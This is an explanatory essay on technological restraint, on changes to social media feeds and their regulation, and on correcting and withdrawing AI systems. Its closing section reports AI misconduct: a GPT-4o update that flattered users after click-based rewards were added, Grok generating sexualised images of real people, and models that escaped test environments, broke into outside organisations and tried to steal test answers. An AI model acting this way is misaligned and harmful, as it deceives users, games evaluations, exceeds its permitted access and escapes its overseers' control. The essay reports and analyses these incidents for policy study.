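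A sceptic can reply that many of the dropped technologies were just unprofitable. If 15 of the 20 would never have been worth building, people held back only 5 of the 85 worthwhile ones, which is again about 6%. The two errors cancel out in this invented example, but nobody knows the real proportions.

Some of Maas's cases are open to this reply. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars and the appeal of touring, but the limits of early batteries seem a likelier main cause. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles soon did the aircraft's intended job better. Maas accepts that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases, but he thinks that in a few others people held back because of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure. To tell these apart, historians would need to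 know what the decision-makers in each case believed at the time.

This problem is smaller for technologies already in wide use. CFCs clearly worked and were profitable, since companies were selling more than a million tons a year. But historians may neglect these cases too. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies, argues that researchers pay more attention to innovation than to how technologies fall out of use. Abandonment also happens on a small scale, with little notice. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) analyses 91 reported cases of abandoned AI systems, 85% of them abandoned after deployment.

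### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

An answer to the sceptic should draw on cases where the technology was plainly valuable. The research group AI Impacts set out to find some, and its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) brings together the lessons.

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, though the benefits are very uncertain, partly because the particles could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole. Climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented even small experiments, and opponents then cite the lack of evidence that the method is safe. The taboo among scientists was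 fragile. After the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics boards had little reason to approve them, because a board takes the blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly anybody blames it for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented.

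Nuclear power is the only one of the three that had spread widely before governments restricted it. Italy banned it, and according to Korzekwa, safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. A technology's cost normally falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the amount built doubles. Because companies built fewer reactors, they missed those savings, and reactors stayed too expensive to compete. Restricting the use of a technology can therefore slow its development.

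These cases are only a partial answer to the sceptic. The benefits to society were large, but it's unclear how much of them any company or government could have captured. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A drug company would not have sold many more Covid vaccines by finishing a month earlier, whereas an AI company can charge customers for a better model as soon as it is ready.

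People can also succeed in holding back a technology that they would have been better off using. AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power cause thousands of deaths a year, mainly through lost public health benefits, and Korzekwa considers public support for the current safety rules a serious mistake.

### The conditions that recur

The successes and failures differ in five main ways.

- An available substitute: drivers could use unleaded petrol and still get to work. People who wanted private messages had no use for encryption that a student could break.
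- Few producers: DuPont and a handful of other companies dominated CFCs, but any good programmer could write encryption software.
- Visible harm: satellite pictures of the ozone hole and measurements of lead in blood gave politicians something to show voters.
- Checkable compliance: scientists could detect illicit CFC-11 in the air thousands of miles from the factories. British customs officers couldn't search Slater's memory.
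- Weak military advantage: no army needed leaded petrol for ordinary cars. Nuclear states cut their arsenals a great deal but kept enough to deter one another.

Sandberg studied a wider set of bans and found similar conditions for success. He finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one authority can decide and enforce. None of the bans he studied was completely effective.

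These conditions come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a formula. The Mechanize founders' choice of examples has the same weakness. Several of the conditions also usually occur together, which makes it hard to say which matters most. Governments can create some of them. In 1987, CFC makers had no good substitute for use in refrigeration, and they developed one because the treaty was coming into force.

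The table below applies the conditions to five technologies. The first two rows are based mostly on the history above, and the other three are judgements about the present. Restricting news feeds here means restricting engagement ranking, and restricting hosted AI means restricting the most capable models.

| Technology | Substitute | Few producers | Visible harm | Checkable compliance | Weak military advantage |
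|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in 1987 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | No | No | No | No | No |
| News feeds | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Hosted AI | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Open-weight AI after release | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

News feeds most resemble CFCs. A few companies run the largest ones, and each could quickly change how it ranks posts. The "partly" for visible harm is the most debatable entry in that row, because researchers disagree about how much damage engagement ranking does, and no measure of that damage is as clear as blood lead levels. Compliance is only partly checkable because an inspector would need access to the live system as well as the published code.

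How well a substitute can replace hosted AI depends on the job. An older or narrower model may be good enough to sort invoices but not to find flaws in software. Compliance is easier to check for hosted AI than for encryption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that governments can track advanced chips as long as only a few factories make them. Most AI chips are in American data centres, though Peter Barnett warns that the number in smaller countries is growing fast. Korzekwa notes that even if inspectors find a data centre, they may struggle to tell whether it is training a new AI model or updating a search engine.

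The "no" for military advantage could matter more than any other entry in the AI rows, judging by how far governments have been willing to go with nuclear weapons. Partly successful restrictions are also riskier with AI. The Montreal Protocol could work despite some cheating, because a factory that secretly made a thousand tons of CFC-11 did roughly a thousandth of the damage of a million tons. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might pose a global risk, in which case restrictions as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

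After release, open-weight AI looks most like encryption. A hosted model can replace an open-weight one for many users, but not for those who chose open weights so that no company could cut off their access. Before release, the same model's row in the table would look much more like the row for hosted AI.

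## Changing recommender systems and news feeds already in use

Companies change their news feeds all the time. Many of the changes are small, like X's adjustments to its multipliers, but in January 2018 Facebook made a much larger one. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over videos and articles that people took in passively.

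### Facebook's 2018 change and its partial reversal

Zuckerberg said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) also found a commercial motive for changing the news feed. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling, and the company feared that people would eventually leave. Its new points system counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text as 5, and a substantial comment as 30.

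People then spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had said they would. Comments kept falling, but more slowly, and the number of people using the site each day mostly improved in tests that August. But many users told the company that their feeds had got worse.

The new formula also rewarded posts that start arguments. Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post mocking things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, while articles on animals and self-care struggled to find readers. One Polish political party estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Both had reasons to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed was losing traffic and the party could avoid responsibility for its own negative posts. But Facebook's data scientists also concluded that the change was having "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

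By the spring of 2020, Facebook had a partial remedy for false content in its news feed. The feed's ranking formula gave a bonus to posts that were likely to draw comments and reshares as they passed from user to user. Removing this bonus reduced false content in early tests, so Facebook removed it for civic and health posts. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other topics if it reduced engagement.

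*Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* recounts that from 2017 the company counted an emoji reaction as five likes, and that it later cut the value of the angry reaction to zero with no effect on engagement. In August 2021 Facebook said it was putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would show people more politics again. The company could still steer its feed in either direction seven years after the 2017 change.

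### What researchers found when they changed people's feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tried the simplest alternative, putting the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a random part of each group had a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual one. The chronological users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil ones on Facebook. Their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

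Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in a letter to *Science* that the usual feed had changed during the experiment. Around election day, Facebook made emergency changes to suppress false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that these changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed by about a quarter, so the algorithm may have looked better at limiting misinformation than it normally was. Guess and colleagues stood by their results. The objection mainly concerns what people saw, and it gives no direct evidence that their attitudes would have changed under the normal algorithm. But it suggests that Facebook could reduce misinformation within days when it wanted to.

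Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking posts by engagement gives people what they want. In February 2023 they had 806 Twitter users judge posts that the algorithm had chosen for them and posts from their chronological feeds. Of the political posts chosen by the algorithm, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer the political posts chosen by the algorithm. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. However, this ranking might also strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views like their own.

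Researchers can also rerank a live feed without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,250 users of X to install a browser extension that reordered posts before they appeared. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the opposing political party or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. Users who saw fewer of them came to feel warmer towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more came to feel colder by a similar amount.

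In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to more people for much longer. They held a competition for alternative ranking systems, picked three winners and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five systems to Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The final sample had 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking.

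Two of the systems moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 credible outlets. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, and the fifth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties.

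On average, the five systems narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Adding news had a clear effect, as did promoting bridging posts while demoting toxic ones, but promoting bridging posts alone had no clear effect.

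These effects are small, and there is some risk that luck produced them. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing had changed and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But three outcomes passed the test, and under the same assumptions, luck would produce three or more false alarms only about 1% of the time. The result for hostility is also close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

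The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and publishers would adjust what they post. That is plausible, since Polish parties and BuzzFeed adjusted to Facebook's formula, but Facebook had not foreseen how they would adjust, which is a reason for caution.

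### Whether switching the algorithm off undoes its effects

An algorithm that has led someone to follow certain accounts can still affect what they see after it is switched off, because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. An experiment that only switches algorithms off could miss this effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, therefore tested switching feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of these users had been on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

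| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

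People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on these questions, but those who left it did not move back. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, whose share of posts fell from 27% to 11%.

Gauthier and colleagues then examined what people new to the algorithm would have seen in a chronological feed after the experiment. Because they had started following conservative accounts, that feed would have contained 60% more posts from such accounts than the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting. This is one possible explanation for the 2020 result on Facebook and Instagram, where people had used the algorithm for years before Guess and colleagues switched it off.

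The explanation is persuasive, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers never switched the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people. Users who had already chosen the chronological feed may also care more about controlling what they see, which could make them respond differently. The group that showed no change was about three times as large as the group that did, so sample size does not explain the difference. The findings also cover only one platform during one summer, and the platform's owner can change what it promotes.

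Leaving a platform seems to have a stronger effect, as one would expect if the accounts people follow matter. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. A company could try something milder, such as asking users whether they still want to follow the accounts its recommendations introduced, but none of these experiments tested that. Engineers can restore an old ranking formula in hours, but the accounts people follow and some of their opinions will stay changed.

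### A feed without profiling in the European Union

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use a profile of the user's behaviour and characteristics. Users must be able to reach the setting directly and easily. Meta offered a chronological timeline on Facebook and Instagram but hid the option and did not let users make it the default, according to DutchNews.nl (2025).

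The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Meta's apps returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed users' autonomy. It gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for Dutch users and easier to find.

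Meta said the work would take at least six to twelve months. A higher court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta reported making the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. Meta could evidently change the feed much faster than it had said, and it made the changes only for the Netherlands.

The court had set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million. In March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal raised the maximum to €10 million in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), because the old cap gave a company of Meta's wealth too little reason to comply. The new maximum is still small for Meta, at roughly half an hour of its 2025 revenue, which was about $200 billion, or $23 million an hour.

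The judges set aside Bits of Freedom's complaint that people who chose the feed without profiling lost some of the apps' functions, because the group had not attached a formal claim to it. Meta has asked the Dutch Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, and argues that regulators at the European level should decide such matters. Fabbri points out that it is also unclear how many people will use the option now that they can find it.

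Evidence from elsewhere suggests that how many people use such an option depends on how prominent it is. On X, which showed its algorithmic and chronological feeds side by side in 2023, about a quarter of the active users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the chronological one. Internal data cited by the Knight-Georgetown Institute showed that fewer than 2% of those eligible had adopted some of Meta's optional safety tools for young people. The comparison is rough because the people and the tools were different, but a right to switch something off probably does little for users who never see the option.

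### European cases on addictive design

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has also begun to challenge the default design. Its first, modest success involved an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024, which gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case within weeks. TikTok suspended the rewards and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

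The Commission's cases against the main apps are still open. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos, could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram in July. If it confirms them, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion, over a thousand times the Dutch maximum.

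In November the European Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that in tests by the campaign group Amnesty International, an account set up as a child's went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in under an hour.

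Dittmer thinks the law's main weakness is that regulators must prove a violation without having first set clear standards. She would require companies to prove their designs are safe, and would ban infinite scroll and autoplay. So far, none of the three preliminary findings of 2026 has forced a change to the feeds Europeans use.

### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China gave users a more general right to switch recommendations off in rules that took effect in March 2022. Companies must offer either a way to turn off personalised recommendations or an option that doesn't use personal characteristics, and they must let users delete the labels the system has attached to them. They may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies whose systems can influence public opinion must also register them with the government, which published descriptions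 of 30 registered algorithms in August 2022.

The large Chinese apps added the switches, so the rules changed products that hundreds of millions of people already used. But journalists found some of the switches several menus deep, and a company can technically comply with such a rule while leaving most people on the personalised feed. In November 2024 the authorities began a new campaign against addictive recommendations and echo chambers, which suggests the rules had not solved either problem.

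The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values", which in China means values the Communist Party approves of. The rules are good evidence that a government can redirect recommender systems in wide use, but they also show that it may do so for its own benefit.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty.

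By mid-January 2026 the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian government. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15. Some children had several, and some accounts may have been unused for years. The figure leaves out any new accounts opened with a false birth date. Children could still watch many videos without logging in, and some got past face scans that estimated their age.

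American students in the TikTok experiment would have paid for everyone to quit together, which suggests why a general ban might be easier on children than one imposed only by their own parents. A child misses less if all her friends lose their accounts at the same time. But this works only if most of them leave. If half the class gets round the ban, the children who obey it are in nearly the same position as the students who had to quit alone.

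An age limit also doesn't change the feed that a teenager gets once she turns 16. Dittmer criticizes governments, including most EU members, for turning to teenage bans as a quick fix instead of regulating the companies' designs. Governments can do both, though, and some may prefer a ban because they can pass it without deciding what a good feed would look like.

### American verdicts and settlements

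In the United States, pressure to change these systems has come mostly from courts. On 24 March 2026, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded one plaintiff almost $6 million, according to QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026). Neither verdict required a redesign, but thousands of similar claims were pending.

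Meta settled with most of the states that August, less than ten days into another trial, agreeing to pay at least $12 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. Facebook and Instagram will cut them off after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. The court has entered the judgment, so the deadlines for the changes are now running, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

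The settlement leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *Meta's $18 billion settlement* (2026) that the personalised feed remains the default. A Stanford researcher quoted in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) notes that infinite scroll stays too. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. An expert in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) says a determined teenager could also get round the limits. Meta has, however, promised to look for second accounts.

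American governments use settlements partly because the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what they can order by law. In 2024, California passed a law restricting personalised feeds for minors, which Meta challenged in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Keller (2026) argues in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that settlements let officials obtain changes that would be unconstitutional as laws, without giving the public a real chance to object. This is a serious problem even for someone who likes the changes, because officials could use the same method to obtain worse ones.

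### The cost in users' time

A company might agree that its feed could be better but say it can't afford to improve it. Platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers, so a less engaging feed could lose both users and money to a rival. Meta (2026) made a version of this argument when it announced the settlement, saying that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another."

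Several of the experiments measured how much less people would use a platform if its feed changed. In the 2020 study, Facebook users with the normal feed spent 73% more time on the site than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced time on the site by about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). The table compares this with the other results.

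| Change to the feed | Platform | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order, 2020 | Facebook | About 21% less time |
| Chronological order, 2020 | Instagram | About 11% less time |
| Chronological order, 2023 | X | No clear change in engagement |
| Five alternative rankings, 2024–25 | Facebook | 22 seconds a day less |
| Five alternative rankings, 2024–25 | Reddit | 12 seconds a day less |
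| Five alternative rankings, 2024–25 | X | 19 seconds a day more |

The objection is strong against a purely chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram. Few companies would willingly give up a fifth of the time people spend on their platform, and Guess and colleagues found signs that people given a chronological Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The objection is much weaker against reranking. Most of the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested increased the time people spent on X, so they conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

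Those seconds cover only desktop computers, where people do little of their scrolling, so the proportional loss on Facebook may be larger than it looks. The participants' friends also kept the ordinary feed. If a whole platform changed its ranking, people might post different things, and the effect on time could go either way. Time spent is also an imperfect measure of what a company loses. In 2018, Facebook accepted a fall in time spent to keep people coming back each day.

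A rule that binds every large platform removes much of the competitive disadvantage, as exhaust standards did for carmakers. The Digital Services Act works this way within the EU. Meta's settlement is meant to do something similar by contract. If TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, Meta will owe the states about $5 billion more, and its daily limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one. TikTok has since settled with Alabama, though Keller considers its product commitments weaker than Meta's.

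According to Bansal and Hendrix, the settlement also allows the industry to be treated as no longer united if a new, similar app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. Regulators would have to extend their rules to such an app fairly quickly, or the older companies would have a good argument for no longer following them.

Reranking posts by their content seems to cost platforms little, but a government that ordered it would be deciding which political posts people see, and American courts would probably strike the order down. A chronological option or a time limit avoids most of that problem because it applies to every post alike. But it is more likely to reduce the time people spend on the platform, and therefore advertising revenue, so companies have more reason to hide or delay it.

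## Correcting and withdrawing AI systems already in use

The company that runs a hosted AI model can change it for every user at once, much as X can change a multiplier in its feed. But somebody first has to find out that the model needs changing. A full correction takes five steps:

1. Notice: someone sees that the system is doing harm and tells the people who can act.
2. Trace: engineers work out what caused the fault.
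3. Decide: the company, a regulator or a court weighs the harm against the cost of acting.
4. Change or withdraw: the company repairs the system, restores an older version or switches it off.
5. Check: someone tests whether the fault has really gone.

### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering model

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

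OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company responded. The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday staff could tell from users' reactions that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

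OpenAI could roll back the update before it had found the fault because it still had the older version. The update had added a reward signal (a score used in training to rate the model's answers) based on users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI later said it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and clicks for 20%, the honest answer ranks first, with 7.2 points to 6.6. If the main signal's share falls to 60% and clicks make up the other 40%, the flattering answer ranks first, with 7.2 points to 6.4.

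Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users in the trial liked it. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have been just as misleading, because it would also have measured users' approval, and people often like flattery.

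OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised that personality or honesty problems could block a launch even when quantitative results were good. The programmer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). The second statement is still OpenAI's own account, and the company was fairly tentative about the cause.

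This case was easy because hundreds of millions of people could see the fault, and hardly anyone had come to depend on a version that was only a few days old. OpenAI met much more resistance when it tried to retire GPT-4o altogether. Restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice that weekend.

### The restrictions on Grok's image tool

The fault in Grok, the chatbot built into X, was just as visible, but the company was slower to correct it. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

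On 9 January 2026 X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers, but people could still use the Grok app and website for free. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. That same day X said that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images elsewhere in its service in countries where they were illegal.

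X acted without a court order, after two governments cut off access and others threatened penalties. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but public pressure and official action together changed a widely used product within about three weeks.

After the new restrictions, Grok's public account produced far fewer sexualised images, but users could still get them privately. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another in ordinary clothes and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person pictured had not agreed. Just after the restrictions began, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In late January it complied with 29 of 43 (67%).

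Reuters also tried the same requests on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which refused. So X and its sister company xAI could have avoided the remaining fault by restricting Grok further. Outsiders discovered this fault only because they repeated the test after the announcement.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Some systems are so harmful, or work so badly, that their owners give up on repairing them. *To Build or Not to Build?* found 91 cases of abandonment in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. A search of the database's 2,109 entries for responses such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" produced 143 results. The study excluded 52 of these, mostly because no AI system was involved or because the owner had only modified the system or later brought it back.

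Ethical concerns, often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. Complaints from the public or experts contributed to about half, and legal problems to about 40%. Poor performance and other technical difficulties contributed to roughly a quarter, and a shortage of money or staff contributed to only four decisions.

A small survey of people who build or manage AI systems gave very different results. It collected 12 abandoned projects and five that respondents thought their employers should have abandoned. Technical difficulties affected 14 of these 17 projects, limited resources nine, and ethical concerns only three. Most of the abandoned projects ended before release.

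The difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. An incident database records systems that caused public controversy, while a survey can also find projects unknown outside the company. Public explanations may also be incomplete. When Stanford researchers took down the public demo of Alpaca, a language model that critics said spread misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned its running costs but not the misinformation.

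The finding that 85% of the 91 systems had already been in use therefore doesn't show how often organisations abandon AI after release. Suppose organisations drop 300 projects before release and 100 afterwards. If journalists report 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, the database will contain three early cases and 20 late ones. About 87% of the recorded cases will have ended after release, compared with 25% of all cases. To estimate the chance that a faulty system gets withdrawn, researchers would also need to count the faulty systems that stayed in use, and many of those never become public either.

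Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied how campaigns against harmful algorithms succeed. They chose 40 cases for their variety and good records, so the share in which the algorithm was abandoned in at least one place (24 cases, or 60%) does not show how often such campaigns succeed in general. In the process they describe, critics discover a system or its harms, gather evidence and publicise it. The critics then argue with the owner until the owner or a higher authority makes a decision. After that, the system may be shut down and its victims may seek redress.

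Publicity could greatly speed up withdrawal. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for predicting child maltreatment, on which it had spent four years, two weeks after an Associated Press article on the subject. Products that people use directly, such as chatbots, were also withdrawn faster than systems that officials use to make decisions about others. Someone whose application an algorithm has rejected may not know that the algorithm exists.

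Courts were much slower. Arkansas abandoned a system that had cut disabled people's hours of home care only after three years and a court ruling. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice. Dependence on algorithms also made them harder to withdraw, because officials who suddenly lost one had to find and train people to assess applicants. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget for a replacement in advance.

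Withdrawing an algorithm rarely reversed the decisions already made with it. Employers didn't reconsider rejected applicants, and child welfare agencies didn't reopen closed cases. Britain was an exception in 2020, when exam authorities replaced algorithm-assigned grades with teachers' assessments.

A system can also return under another name. PredPol, which sold software that predicted where crimes would occur, renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software. It still had contracts with dozens of other American cities, and another police technology company bought some of its intellectual property in 2023. Each police force could stop using the software, but none could stop the company from selling it elsewhere.

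### What the European Commission can order

A regulator with power over a model's provider can act on the model for a much larger market. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. It also opened a complaints service and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These could help officials notice faults that a company has not reported.

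The Commission can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can request access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU only after officials had been asking for months, according to The Next Web. The new powers should make a practical difference, because a provider that blocks an evaluation now risks a fine for that alone.

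If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce it. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act's definition of "recall" includes disabling them, which a provider of a hosted service can do without collecting any copies. Before requesting any of these measures, officials may discuss the problem with the provider and make its promises legally binding.

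The law calls these measures requests, but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores one. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers don't yet apply to every model. According to European Commission guidance, the Act doesn't apply until 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. That group includes GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but not GPT-5, which it released five days after the cut-off.

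Using the powers could also provoke political retaliation. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. An official who wants to withdraw an American model may therefore have to consider possible harm to European exporters as well as the model's risks.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

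The first case to test the new powers involves models that attacked other organisations while their own developers were testing them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The Next Web reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

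Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked about security, including whether the companies test models in environments the models can't escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". So as of 6 December it had not announced an investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic, or any finding against them.

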